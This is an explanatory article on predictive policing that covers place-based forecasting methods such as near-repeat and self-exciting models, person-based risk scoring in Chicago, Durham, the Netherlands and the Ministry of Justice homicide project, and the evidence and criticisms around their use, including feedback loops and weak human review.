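# Predictive policing and the risks of acting on its predictions without human intervention

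## What is predictive policing, and who uses it?

Predictive policing is the use of statistical or AI systems to forecast where crime will occur, or which people are likely to commit it, and to direct police work based on those forecasts. Police were guessing where crime would occur long before they had software to predict it. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist and former police officer, recalled in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), the proceedings of an American workshop, that when he joined the police forty years earlier, a sergeant sent extra officers wherever the sergeant expected trouble. A forecasting system replaces that hunch with a calculation based on police records, and it can do so for every street in a city at once.

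The systems come in two forms. Place-based forecasting predicts where and when crime is likely, usually as small cells on a map for officers to patrol. Person-based scoring estimates how likely a named individual is to offend, reoffend or become a victim. A wrong forecast wastes some patrol time and brings residents unwanted attention, while a wrong score can affect the same person over repeated encounters with police. Scott Mourtgos, a Salt Lake City police officer and researcher, told the same workshop that American police use person-based scoring much less than place-based forecasting.

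It is unclear exactly what counts as predictive policing, partly because police and vendors have grown wary of the term. David Weisburd, the criminologist who chaired the workshop, noted that nobody has a precise definition and that people often avoid the term even where it fits, preferring "automated", "dynamic" or "data-driven". Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, expected vendors to build prediction into the case-management software that officers already use, so a force could acquire forecasting tools without setting out to buy them. Any count of who uses predictive policing is therefore approximate. Facial recognition and automatic transcription often appear in the same lists of police AI, but they are not predictive policing because neither forecasts crime.

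### From a burglary report to a patrol

A forecast can begin with a householder reporting a break-in. A call handler logs the type of offence, the address and the likely time. Developers use this record and several years of others as training data, the past cases from which they build a model (the program that turns inputs into forecasts). The model might be based on the pattern that after one burglary, others nearby become more likely for a while, like aftershocks. One early American tool borrowed this idea from the study of earthquakes.

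The model gives every cell on the map a risk score for the coming shift, a number or category that expresses the predicted danger. A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the level above which a place or person is flagged. The threshold often depends as much on staffing as on statistics, since a force with cars for twenty cells cannot patrol two hundred. The software then shows the flagged cells as a recommendation, typically as boxes on a map, and some products also advise officers on what to do there.

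A sergeant may compare the map with what she knows about the area and decide whether to send a car. A force could also connect the map to its dispatch system, so that the system sends a car without anyone reviewing the assignment. Many arrangements fall between these, including one where the sergeant can refuse an assignment but never does. Officers then drive through the cell, park in it, or stop and search someone. If they find cannabis, they record it against that location, and the record becomes training data for later forecasts. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

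Person-based scoring follows the same stages. Operation LASER, a Los Angeles programme, gave people points for things like an arrest with a handgun or a gang affiliation, and officers received pictures and details of the highest scorers. Officers decided for themselves what to do when they met one of these people, and according to the sociologist Sarah Brayne, their responses varied widely. So officers made the final decision, but they had little guidance on what the score was for. Nancy La Vigne, then director of the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, argued that the policing that follows a prediction matters as much as the prediction itself.

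The weakest part of predictive policing may be its data. Police data contain offences that somebody reported or that officers found, and the gap between this recorded crime and the crime committed varies by offence. Victims often report burglary, partly because insurers ask for a crime number. People don't report their own drug possession, so it enters the data mostly when officers discover it, which depends on where they were looking. A model trained on these records forecasts future records, and how well it also forecasts crime depends on how closely recorded crime matches crime committed.

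Even with perfect data, forecasts go wrong in two ways. Suppose a city is divided into 10,000 cells and burglars will strike in 20 of them tonight. The software flags 100 cells as high risk, and 5 of them are burgled. The other 95 are false positives, and the 15 burgled cells it did not flag are false negatives. Its precision, the share of flags that prove right, is 5%. Flagging 100 cells at random would catch 0.2 burgled cells on average, so this imaginary system does 25 times better than chance, but 19 out of 20 of its flags are still wrong. Both figures are accurate, but vendors and critics tend to cite different ones.

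A lower threshold would catch more of the burglaries but raise more false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse. No threshold eliminates both missed burglaries and false alarms. Also, if a patrol car scares off a burglar, the forecast was right but is recorded as a false positive.

### A short history

Statistical prediction entered criminal justice in the 1920s, when the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess identified which facts about prisoners were associated with success or failure on parole. Police, meanwhile, marked crimes with pins on wall maps. In 1994 the New York Police Department introduced CompStat, a system of regular meetings in which commanders had to answer for computer-mapped figures on recent crime in their precincts. William Bratton, the commissioner who introduced it, later ran the Los Angeles police, and in 2008 he began working with federal agencies on predicting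 crime. The National Institute of Justice held its first symposium on predictive policing the following year.

Commercial software followed quickly. PredPol, founded in 2012 by a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, sold burglary and car-crime forecasts to police departments across the country. Chicago compiled a Strategic Subject List of people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot, and the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of "prolific offenders". Promoters presented these tools as objective, and in particular as a remedy for racial bias in policing.

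American cities retreated from predictive policing over about two years. Los Angeles ended LASER in 2019 after its police inspector general found no strong evidence that the programme cut crime, amid civil rights complaints about uneven enforcement and opacity. Chicago dropped its list after a similar investigation. In June 2020, weeks after the murder of George Floyd, Santa Cruz in California, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing. La Vigne has since acknowledged that the early federal investment strayed from its purpose. Her institute had wanted forecasts that would help cities find and fix the causes of hotspots, but the result was too often heavier policing of the people who lived there.

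Some interest in predictive policing remained, and by 2024 it was growing again as AI improved. Weisburd told the workshop that policing might be "on the precipice of a new era", this time with past experience to learn from.

### Who uses it in 2026

Britain is now among the most active countries in predictive policing, and one of the better documented. Much of the publicity concerns PoliceAI, a national centre that opened on 10 June 2026 to test AI tools and spread them through the 43 police forces of England and Wales. The centre has £75 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). It is one of a range of projects that share £115 million, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), although Science & Technology in Policing's January announcement, *New £115m AI centre for policing will help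 catch more criminals quicker* (2026), attributed the whole sum to PoliceAI.

Very little of this is predictive policing. The centre's first-year priorities are tools that summarise case files, sort digital evidence, search CCTV and transcribe calls, not crime forecasting. PoliceAI will not rule on whether a force should use a given tool. The UK government leaves that decision, and any operational decision based on a tool's output, to chief officers.

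In August 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced an interactive crime map of England and Wales that would "detect, track and predict" knife crime and pick up early signs of anti-social behaviour. It is due to be fully operational by 2030, with an initial £4 million for prototypes. The map is meant to forecast where crime will happen, but the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* lists among its possible inputs criminal records and the behavioural patterns of known offenders, shared between police, councils and social services. Using such data would blur the distinction between forecasting places and monitoring people. A second phase, which began in April 2026, also covers theft, retail crime and violence against women and girls. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) gives the target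 for its local pilots as a 30% cut in the crimes they address, starting with knife crime.

The Home Office has made a simpler map, which is already in use. It divides England and Wales into 1.46 million hexagons, each about the size of ten football pitches, and shows every recorded knife offence. In its April 2026 plan to halve knife crime, the UK government reports that all the offences in a year fell within less than 2.5% of the hexagons. This is limited evidence that knife crime is concentrated, because police record roughly 50,000 knife offences a year, which could fill no more than about 3.5% of the hexagons even if no two happened in the same one. The counts for individual hexagons are better evidence, since three in central Birmingham had 18 or 19 knife offences each.

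This map shows past offences, not predicted ones, but police act on it much as they would on a forecast. The UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* promises the mapped areas more patrols, new cameras, live facial recognition and knife-detecting arches, with over £26 million for 27 forces. West Midlands Police's data lab went further and built its own model to forecast knife crime by place and time. According to the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, the aim is to make better decisions about patrols.

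The best source for the wider picture is Probable Futures, a university project that spent a year looking for AI tools used in the criminal justice system of England and Wales and found 70. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the campaign group Liberty, overstates this finding as "over 70 AI tools in use". Northumbria University, which led the project, counts 27 as live and around 34 as trials or pilots. The tools do everything from call handling to drafting witness statements, and only some predict crime or offending.

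Statewatch's *England and Wales*, an article by a civil liberties group that went through the map in August 2026, picks out several that do:

| Police force | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| West Yorkshire | Corvus IOM Case | Scores how likely an individual is to reoffend |
| Avon and Somerset | Qlik Sense | Estimates the risk that someone will offend or become a victim |
| Lincolnshire | CESIUM | Searches police systems for children at risk of exploitation |

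Avon and Somerset Police describes Qlik Sense as primarily a way to visualise demand, trends and harm, while Probable Futures classes it as risk prediction. The government has promised a public register of police AI, which might settle such disagreements. But ministers expect the register to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, and Statewatch points out that forces could then leave tools off it to protect investigations or commercial interests.

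Since 2017, Danish police have used POL-INTEL, an intelligence platform that runs on software from the American company Palantir. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a man reported for abusing his partner will attack her again. The European Union has banned one narrow kind of person-based scoring since February 2025, but much of predictive policing remains lawful there.

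In the United States, some police departments still buy place-based forecasts, and the federal Border Patrol has adopted something closer to person-based scoring. The agency runs license-plate camera readings through software that flags suspicious driving patterns. Local police then often stop the driver on an unrelated pretext, which hides the Border Patrol's role.

Police in the Indian state of Maharashtra have set up an AI system called MARVEL, partly to predict crime. China has gone furthest. Police in Suzhou adopted crime forecasting in 2013, and authorities in Xinjiang have used a predictive platform to pick out people for detention in re-education camps.

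### The case for it, and the objections

Police who favour these tools argue that officers are scarce, so most streets have no patrol at any given moment and someone has to choose which ones do. They say this choice matters because crime clusters in a few places and among a few people. They also argue that preventing an offence spares someone from becoming a victim, which solving it afterwards cannot do.

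Critics argue that police records show where officers have looked as well as where crime happens, so forecasts can send patrols back to the same neighbourhoods. They also object that person-based lists expose people to police attention, and sometimes harsher treatment, for things they have not done. Many of the systems are opaque, so the people affected have little to challenge. Evidence that the tools reduce crime is limited. The officer who is supposed to check the output may also be a weak safeguard. Northumbria University reports that the "human in the loop" often exists in name only.

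Dropping the software would not end the argument, though. La Vigne warned that police without predictive algorithms would still use data to decide where to send officers. Ratcliffe thinks the algorithms are imperfect but defends them because nobody could inspect a sergeant's hunch.

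## How does software forecast where crime will happen?

Place-based systems rank map cells by expected crime. They differ in which past crimes they count, how fast they discount older ones, and whether they use data other than crime records. The simplest method requires little more than a spreadsheet.

### Counting and smoothing

An analyst can lay a grid over the city, count the burglaries in each cell over a past period, and send officers to the cells with the most. This assumes that crime will continue where it has already happened. The Home Office's hexagon map of knife crime shows this kind of count.

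The hard part is choosing the period over which to count crimes. A three-day count picks up a new outbreak quickly but leaves nearly every cell at zero, while a three-year count is steadier but may point to a problem that has gone away. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes examples of both approaches. A foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia ranked places on three years of crime, giving the latest year full weight, the year before half and the earliest a quarter. Crime analysts in Los Angeles worked mainly from seven-day maps and placed their patrol boxes over the most recent crimes.

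Counting also depends on where the grid lines fall. Four burglaries around a crossroads could land in four different cells, and none of those cells would stand out. Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a smooth bump over each past crime and adding the bumps together. It uses the same dates and addresses, and officers see a heat map with the hottest areas marked for patrol.

This method assumes that risk falls gradually with distance from a past crime, which is only roughly true of cities. *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2011) points out that a commercial zone with no homes to burgle may lie 100 metres from a residential street, so the width of the bump matters a good deal. On the paper's Los Angeles data, a standard statistical procedure gave a width of about 300 metres, but a width of 130 metres predicted more of the burglaries.

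*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) treats a density map of the past month's crimes as the closest match to ordinary hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols where crime has been high. Such a map gives a burglary from yesterday the same weight as one from four weeks ago.

### Near repeats

Burglary risk rises sharply after a burglary and then fades, so a forecast that weights all past burglaries equally loses useful information. Researchers call the follow-up offences near repeats. In Merseyside, Shane Johnson and Kate Bowers found that burglary rates were raised for one to two months within 300 to 400 metres of a burgled home.

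There are two explanations for repeat burglaries at or near the same house. The "boost" explanation is that the first burglary raises the risk of another, because the burglar now knows the layout and comes back or tries the neighbours. The "flag" explanation is that the house was always an easy target and burglars keep noticing this. Both produce clusters in the data, but they call for different responses. Patrols might help for a few days after a burglary if there is a boost, but streets that were always easy targets may need better locks.

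Precobs, a German product, uses a set of rules based on the boost account. The software checks each new burglary report for the location, method, stolen goods and date. It treats some details as triggers, which suggest a professional who will return, and others, such as smashed window glass, as anti-triggers, which suggest an amateur who won't. The rules can therefore only be used to predict burglaries by people who behave like professionals. If a report passes, the software issues an alert covering a radius of about 250 metres for one to seven days. A police officer reassesses the alert before patrols go out.

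A prospective hotspot map applies the same idea to every past burglary, but uses a weight instead of a yes-or-no rule. In one version, each burglary's weight is 1 ÷ ((1 + weeks since it happened) × (1 + distance in half-cells)). A burglary that just happened at the same spot has a weight of 1, and one from a week ago, half a cell away, has a weight of a quarter. Burglaries more than two months old or more than 400 metres away have a weight of zero.

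In the 2011 paper, Mohler and colleagues analyzed 5,376 burglaries reported in part of the San Fernando Valley over two years. They estimated that about 13% had been triggered by an earlier burglary, and most of those were at the same house as the earlier one. This statistical estimate suggests that rules based on near repeats could catch only about one burglary in eight. The rest count as background burglaries, which occur independently of earlier ones at a rate that varies from place to place.

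### Self-exciting models

A self-exciting point process combines this background risk with the temporary risk that follows a crime. It is the aftershock model that PredPol's founders borrowed from seismology. In the version that the Los Angeles police tried, the formula for a single cell is:

expected rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the cell, of θ × ω × exp(−ω × days since the crime)

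The background rate is the cell's long-run level of crime per day. Theta (θ) is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly triggers. Omega (ω) sets how fast the effect fades, and a triggered crime happens 1/ω days later on average. The exponential term starts at 1 on the day of the crime and shrinks towards zero.

For example, a cell might have a background rate of 0.05 burglaries a day, a θ of 0.3, an ω of 0.2, and past burglaries 2 and 10 days ago.

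| Source of risk | Burglaries per day | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.050 | 51% |
| Burglary 2 days ago | 0.040 | 41% |
| Burglary 10 days ago | 0.008 | 8% |
| Total | 0.098 | 100% |

The two burglaries have roughly doubled the expected rate, to 0.098 a day, which means a 9% chance of at least one burglary tomorrow and a 91% chance of none. If burglaries are spread evenly over the day, an officer who parks there for an hour has about a 1 in 240 chance of being there when one happens.

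The example also assumes an unusually high burglary rate. A background rate of 0.05 a day is 18 burglaries a year in an area the size of a city block. If the San Fernando Valley burglaries were spread evenly over cells of that size, each cell would have one about every five and a half years. The example cell's rate is about a hundred times higher, which would put it at or near the top of most lists, yet on most days it has no burglaries. In the Foothill division of Los Angeles, the software marked 20 boxes a day, and 22 crimes occurred in them over about 62 days. That is one crime for every 56 boxes, though patrols may have prevented crimes in some of them.

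The software has to estimate the background rate, θ and ω from past records, which don't show whether a burglary was triggered by an earlier one. It uses the expectation-maximization algorithm, which starts with a guess at these three quantities and alternates between two steps. In the first step, it divides responsibility for each past crime between the background and the earlier crimes in the cell, in proportion to their contributions to the rate. The table's last column shows these shares for a hypothetical burglary today in the example cell. In the second step, it recalculates the three quantities from all the shares. For instance, θ becomes the fraction of all crimes credited to earlier crimes. The software repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

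The background term, which represents steady risk, seems to improve forecasts. Mohler and colleagues compared a self-exciting model with a prospective hotspot map on 2005 data, using each to flag a tenth of the area. The model's flagged areas contained 660 of the 2,627 burglaries, and the map's contained 547. They attributed the difference to the map's omission of steady risk, which produces the ordinary burglaries that start each cluster.

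The single-cell formula adds nothing to a cell's score for a burglary just over the cell boundary, even one next door, which is odd for a near-repeat model. The original 2011 model let risk spread across space, and later research does the same. *Optimal Intervention for Self-triggering Spatial Networks with Application to Urban Crime Analytics* (2025) fits a version to Los Angeles data in which each crime raises the risk around it, following a bell-shaped curve. Its background is a weighted density map of past crimes, so the newer method still includes the older one.

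### Adding facts about the place

The methods described so far forecast crime from records of past crime. Risk terrain modelling, which Joel Caplan and Leslie Kennedy developed at Rutgers University, starts from the features of a place. An analyst supplies a map of features that might attract crime or make it easier, such as bars, bus stops and empty buildings. The software tests whether past offences cluster near each feature, and at what distance, and discards the features that make no difference. For each cell, it then multiplies the risks associated with the remaining features. If being near a bar tripled the risk of robbery and being near a bus stop doubled it, a cell near both would score six times as high as a cell near neither.

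Officers see a map of risky cells and the features responsible, so the city can address those features as well as send a patrol. The method can also flag a place that has no recorded crime yet. But bars and bus stops rarely move, so the map barely changes from week to week. Mohler and colleagues accept that fixed features help to find chronic hotspots, but their own model leaves these features out and estimates chronic risk from the crimes themselves.

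*Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) adds fixed features of places to a self-exciting model. This bears on the old problem of telling whether one burglary makes another more likely ("boost") or repeated burglaries only reflect a place's lasting risk ("flag"). A model without these features may attribute a steady run of burglaries on an always risky street to boost.

The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System uses machine learning. It divides the country into cells 125 metres square and builds a very large table with a row for each cell in each period. The columns include recent crimes, neighbourhood statistics, the distance to the homes of known suspects, and whether a crime followed. A program learns which combinations of values went with crime in the past and uses them to forecast crime in the coming period. Officers see the forecasts as coloured squares on a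 map.

The developers assume only that past patterns will continue, so they don't need a theory of how burglars behave. This makes it easier to add data but harder to explain to an officer why an area was flagged. It also makes the distinction between forecasting places and scoring people less clear, since the software can mark an area as high-risk partly because of who lives nearby, even though the map shows no names.

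### From a ranking to a patrol

In the Los Angeles trials of 2011 to 2013, commanders used the software's rankings to direct patrols. Police computers sent new crime reports to the company's servers every hour. At 4 a.m. the software refitted its model to the latest 365 days of records, scored every 150-metre cell and put the top 20 on a map. Patrol commanders printed the map with a list of the nearest cross streets and handed out copies at roll call. They told officers to use any spare time to "get in the box" and let them choose their own tactics. Officers used the terminal in their car to log when they arrived and left.

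Some settings were chosen more for convenience than for criminological reasons. Mohler and colleagues used 150-metre cells because that was the size of a city block in Foothill, and they describe the choice of 365 days as subjective. Smaller cells might have worked better statistically, but officers find many small areas harder to patrol than a few larger ones.

The software flagged the 20 highest-ranked cells for each shift, with no minimum level of risk, however busy the division expected the shift to be. The map showed officers a box around each cell but not the chance of a crime there, which might be 9% or 2%. Officers also couldn't tell whether the software or a human analyst had chosen the boxes, because the printouts looked the same. The analyst chose them on randomly selected days, after spending up to two hours with crime maps and reports.

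The software turned crime reports into a printed map without anyone having to approve individual boxes. Officers then decided whether to go to a box and what to do there, but they had little information with which to judge the forecast.

Some research systems produce a patrol route or an assignment instead of a map, so a supervisor might have no separate forecast to question. Semsar and colleagues describe work on reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. In one design, simulated patrols earn a reward for being where a crime happens and a penalty when a crime happens with no patrol there. Another design learns dispatch and rescheduling together.

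### Which crimes go in

The formula treats every record alike, so the choice of crime types may matter more than the choice of algorithm. Suppose the records were of drug offences, and officers had found cannabis in the example cell 2 and 10 days ago. The expected rate would double, as before. But if officers found the cannabis because they happened to spend both days there, the doubling would reflect their own movements. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) therefore describes PredPol as a forecast of recorded incidents, not of crime.

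The Los Angeles trials avoided the worst of this by forecasting only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police usually learn about only when victims report them. A parallel test with Kent Police in England also covered criminal damage, robbery and violence. The algorithm itself does not impose such limits. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of programme evaluations, the algorithm uses the date, time, location and type of crime, and the data included incidents discovered by police as well as those reported by residents.

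Crime reports are also incomplete. Semsar and colleagues used national reporting rates to estimate that the average crime in their Baltimore data had about a 40% chance of being reported. If that chance varies between neighbourhoods, those where people are less likely to report crimes will look safer than they are.

Discovered crime can also influence forecasts of other offences. Some models use one type of crime to forecast another, giving each type of earlier crime its own θ. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) reports that disorderly conduct and public drunkenness have helped to forecast serious violence, perhaps because minor trouble escalates. But police often record those offences because an officer was there to see them. A department could truthfully say that such a system forecasts violent crime even if much of its input depended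 on where officers had been.

### What is still in use

Counts and density maps are widely used. Most large American police departments already used hotspot maps when PredPol appeared, and they did not need PredPol to keep using them.

Bavaria announced permanent use of Precobs in 2015, and police in several Swiss cantons also tried it. The Dutch police extended the Crime Anticipation System nationwide from 2017. These adoptions are weak evidence of what officers rely on in 2026, because police forces tend to publicize new software more than they publicize its retirement.

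PredPol no longer exists as a company. The Los Angeles police, its original partner, dropped the software in April 2020 without having been able to measure whether it reduced crime. The company renamed itself Geolitica. EFF, an American digital rights group, estimated that it had around 38 cities as customers in 2021. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, began taking over Geolitica's engineers, patents and customers, and said Geolitica would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, the other well-known American forecasting product, in 2018.

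SoundThinking's current patrol product is ResourceRouter, which grew out of HunchLab. SoundThinking (2025) announced that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled in 2024, but didn't give a number. The company still listed the product in March 2026 (SoundThinking, 2026). Transom Capital completed its purchase of SoundThinking on 18 November 2026 (SoundThinking, *Press Releases*).

Marketing for this software has moved away from prediction. SoundThinking's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2024, describes ResourceRouter as software that "directs the deployment" of patrols objectively. Officers see their patrol zones on a phone, along with gate codes and warrants. A division chief in the South Bend, Indiana, police department praised it for letting supervisors track in real time whether officers have completed their directed patrols. A decade earlier, officers in Los Angeles went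 to the box if they had time. The annual report lists "gut-based patrolling" as a problem to solve and calls the field "ripe for AI-based automation".

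## How does software score a person's risk of offending?

Person-based scoring follows the same stages as place-based forecasting, except that developers train the model on people whose later history they know. They choose the outcome to predict, the facts to feed in (called features), the model that combines those facts, and the threshold for a high score. An officer who sees "high risk" on a screen doesn't see these choices, though changing any of them could change who gets that label.

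| System | Predicted outcome | Period | Who gets a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Subject List, Chicago | Shooting someone or being shot | 18 months | Anyone arrested in the previous four years |
| HART, Durham | A serious offence, a lesser one or none | 2 years | People in police custody |
| OxRec, Netherlands | A violent reoffence | 1 or 2 years | Convicted offenders |
| Homicide Prediction Project, England and Wales | Conviction for homicide or similarly grave violence | 9 years | People already convicted (research only) |

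### What counts as offending

Developers cannot observe offending itself, so they instead use events that police or courts record, such as arrests, charges or convictions.

Chicago's score did not separate likely victims from likely offenders. According to a press analysis in the AI Incident Database, being the victim of a shooting or assault was a far better predictor than an arrest for domestic violence or weapons possession, so someone could score highly mainly because they had been shot. Police did not always understand this. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department had confirmed gang membership for only 16.3%, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

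Durham Constabulary, in the north of England, built its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) for custody officers, who decide what happens to people after arrest. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) defines high risk as committing a new serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery or a sexual offence, within two years. Moderate risk means committing only lesser offences in that time, and low risk means committing none. The outcome data came from the force's own computer systems, so if someone forecast as low risk moved to Newcastle, outside the force's area, and robbed a shop there, the forecast could still look correct.

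The UK's Ministry of Justice chose a much broader outcome than the name of its Homicide Prediction Project suggested. The ministry's *Target variable definition* counts 58 offences as "homicide", including grievous bodily harm, intentional strangulation and arson endangering life. The reasoning was that a stabbing may fall short of murder only because an ambulance came quickly. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year, but the project's final report, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025), estimates more than 4,600 convictions a year under a definition of this kind. The researchers followed people for nine years to capture as many cases as possible. A high score therefore meant a raised chance of being convicted of grave violence, not necessarily murder, at some point in nine years.

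Arrests are a poor measure of offending because they depend on the police as well as on the person arrested. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 young men, and 200 in each carry cannabis. Police often search people in one neighbourhood and arrest 40 of the 200, but they seldom visit the other and arrest only 8. A model trained on these arrests would score the men in the first neighbourhood as five times as risky, although both groups offend at the same rate. Testing the model against the next year's arrests would not expose the mistake if police went on searching as before, because those arrests would match the forecast.

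The problem is probably smaller for shootings, since police hear about most of them. But arrests also include people who did nothing. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found that several features in Chicago's model treated everyone arrested as guilty. An arrest still counted towards a person's score if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted him. Separating arrests from convictions would have lowered some people's scores and removed others altogether. The inspector general took no view on whether an arrest by itself predicts involvement in a shooting. It might, even for an innocent person, if it reflects the company he keeps or the street he lives on. Counting the arrest would then improve the forecast, but it would still raise his score for an offence that nobody had proved.

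Convictions are better evidence of guilt, and the Ministry of Justice used only convictions for its outcome. But they come late and leave out offenders whom police did not catch or prosecutors could not convict. Setchi and colleagues describe a dilemma. Serious violence can follow a string of incidents that led to no charge, and acting on those incidents might have prevented it, but acting on the same kind of record could be unfair in other cases. They suggest that police forces build such models only for people with at least one conviction, which would protect people without convictions but miss anyone whose first conviction is for a killing.

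### Which facts go in

Chicago scored everyone its police had arrested in the previous four years, even for nonviolent offenses such as speeding. By July 2018 that came to 399,412 people. The model mostly used counts of events, such as times shot, times assaulted, and arrests for violence or illegal weapons. It also used age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher. The final version dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation. Victims with no arrest record, including people who had been shot, got no score because the police issued identification numbers only to people they had arrested.

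The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. People who had stayed out of trouble kept their old scores, and people whose first arrest came after the last update had none. Some of the underlying records were also plainly wrong. They listed crimes dated after the offender's death, or more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten.

HART used 34 features. Most described the suspect's offending history, and the rest included age, gender and area, according to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers helped to build HART. One feature was the number of intelligence reports that police held on the suspect, so a forecast could change because officers had taken more interest in someone, even if that person had committed no new offence. Another feature was the suspect's postcode. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with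 predictive policing* notes that postcodes can act as a proxy for social background, and that the force was removing some of this information.

Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council used much more than police records. According to Cardoso, their database covered over 90% of Bristol's population and included mental health records, housing status, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. Most of these people may not have been scored, because developers also need records of people who came to no harm to distinguish them from people who did. The models scored both children and adults.

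Eligibility for free school meals is a problematic input to a risk score. In England, children mostly qualify because their parents have little money, which may be associated with many kinds of trouble but is not something the child did or can change. Public service records also cover some families more fully than others. A family in council housing that uses public mental health care will appear in many records, while a richer family with the same problems may pay for a private therapist and appear in none. A model trained on such records can give people higher risk scores because they have used public services.

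The Bristol scores were unreliable despite all this data. Two of the models ran for years before the partners quietly dropped them, having concluded that the scores were inaccurate and "not fit for operational use". Nobody had told Bristol's residents about the scoring, although a police ethics committee had warned in 2016 that the public must know. The force said that a dedicated ethics group reviewed its AI systems, but a records request in 2023 showed that the group had held no meetings, on the grounds that no model had raised potential ethical issues.

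### Formulas and forests

Researchers at Oxford University developed OxRec from the records of released Swedish prisoners, and the Dutch probation service uses an adapted version. Its inputs include age, sex, previous violence, drug use, income and neighbourhood deprivation. OxRec combines them with a regression formula, in which each feature has a fixed weight that multiplies a person's risk up or down:

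chance of violent reoffending within two years = 1 − (baseline)^(combined multiplier)

The baseline is the share of people in a reference group who get through two years without a violent offence. Suppose it is 0.90, so that someone in the reference group has a 10% chance of reoffending. If being young multiplies the risk by 1.6 and being unemployed by 1.25, the combined multiplier is 2, and a young unemployed man's chance is 1 − 0.90², or 19%. (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same with the real ones.)

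The developers published the formula, so anyone with the case file and a calculator can check a score. A defence lawyer could work out how much of the score came from the client's neighbourhood. Even though the formula was public, the Dutch service made errors in applying it.

HART was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the suspect first offended before the age of 18, and ends in a vote for high, moderate or low risk. The developers grew 509 trees from about 104,000 custody records, using a different random selection of cases and features for each. The category with the most votes became the forecast. With three categories, 171 votes could be enough to win, so a suspect could be rated high risk when about two thirds of the trees had voted for a lower category.

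A forest can pick up patterns that a simple formula misses, such as a risk that rises steeply in the teens and then levels off, but in practice nobody can follow how it reaches a result. HART contained over 4.2 million decision points. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that the force could have published them all, but understanding them would have taken a huge amount of time and effort.

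It is unclear whether the extra complexity improves predictions much. Setchi and colleagues compared three kinds of model on the same 40 features for men, using a measure of ranking quality on which random scores would get about 0.045. An ordinary logistic regression, which is closely related to the OxRec formula, got 0.137, and two modern machine-learning methods got 0.139 and 0.140. They recommended the method that got 0.139 because staff could see how each feature contributed to a person's score.

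### Durham's choice of errors

Durham's police decided that the worst mistake was to forecast low risk for a suspect who then committed a serious offence. The developers built the model to make this error rare and accepted more false alarms in return. One common way to do this is to train each decision tree on a larger share of serious cases than police actually see, which makes the trees more likely to predict high risk.

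Urwin, who worked for the force, tested the model on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that the developers had not used to build it. Each row below shows what happened over the next two years to suspects with a given forecast.

| Forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 33.8% | 54.1% | 12.1% |
| Moderate | 9.6% | 63.8% | 26.6% |
| Low | 2.4% | 19.0% | 78.6% |

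The weighting largely achieved what Durham wanted, since few of the suspects rated low risk committed a serious offence. But two thirds of the high-risk forecasts were too high. The model also rated only 53% of the suspects who went on to commit a serious offence as high risk, and most of the others as moderate risk.

The weighting can be defended on the grounds that a missed warning may lead to a death. But a false alarm could do more than make an officer more cautious. In Durham, it could also keep a suspect out of Checkpoint, a programme that aimed to reduce reoffending without taking people to court. Checkpoint was meant for suspects with a moderate forecast, and more than half of the high-risk forecasts in the test were for people who later behaved like the moderate group. Custody officers could still use their own judgement. The force used HART on more than 12,000 people between 2016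 and 2021, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*.

### The homicide-prediction project

The Ministry of Justice project became public in April 2025, when Statewatch released documents it had obtained under freedom of information law. The Guardian (2025) reported that the ministry was developing a "murder prediction" programme, and that officials had since renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment".

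The ministry says this was research. The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), written well before the press coverage, describes a pilot to find out which characteristics raise the risk of homicide, and whether newer methods and police data would improve the estimates. The ministry said it would not use the results on individuals and had no plans to give them to police. Statewatch countered that the internal documents refer to "future operationalisation".

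Both accounts can be true. Nobody has shown that the project's scores affected anyone, but the project was meant to improve the tools that the prison and probation services already use, and those tools do affect people. The services score more than 1,300 people a day for their risk of reoffending, according to figures Statewatch obtained separately. Setchi and colleagues recommend including behaviour in prison in future tools and encourage police forces to develop their own predictors.

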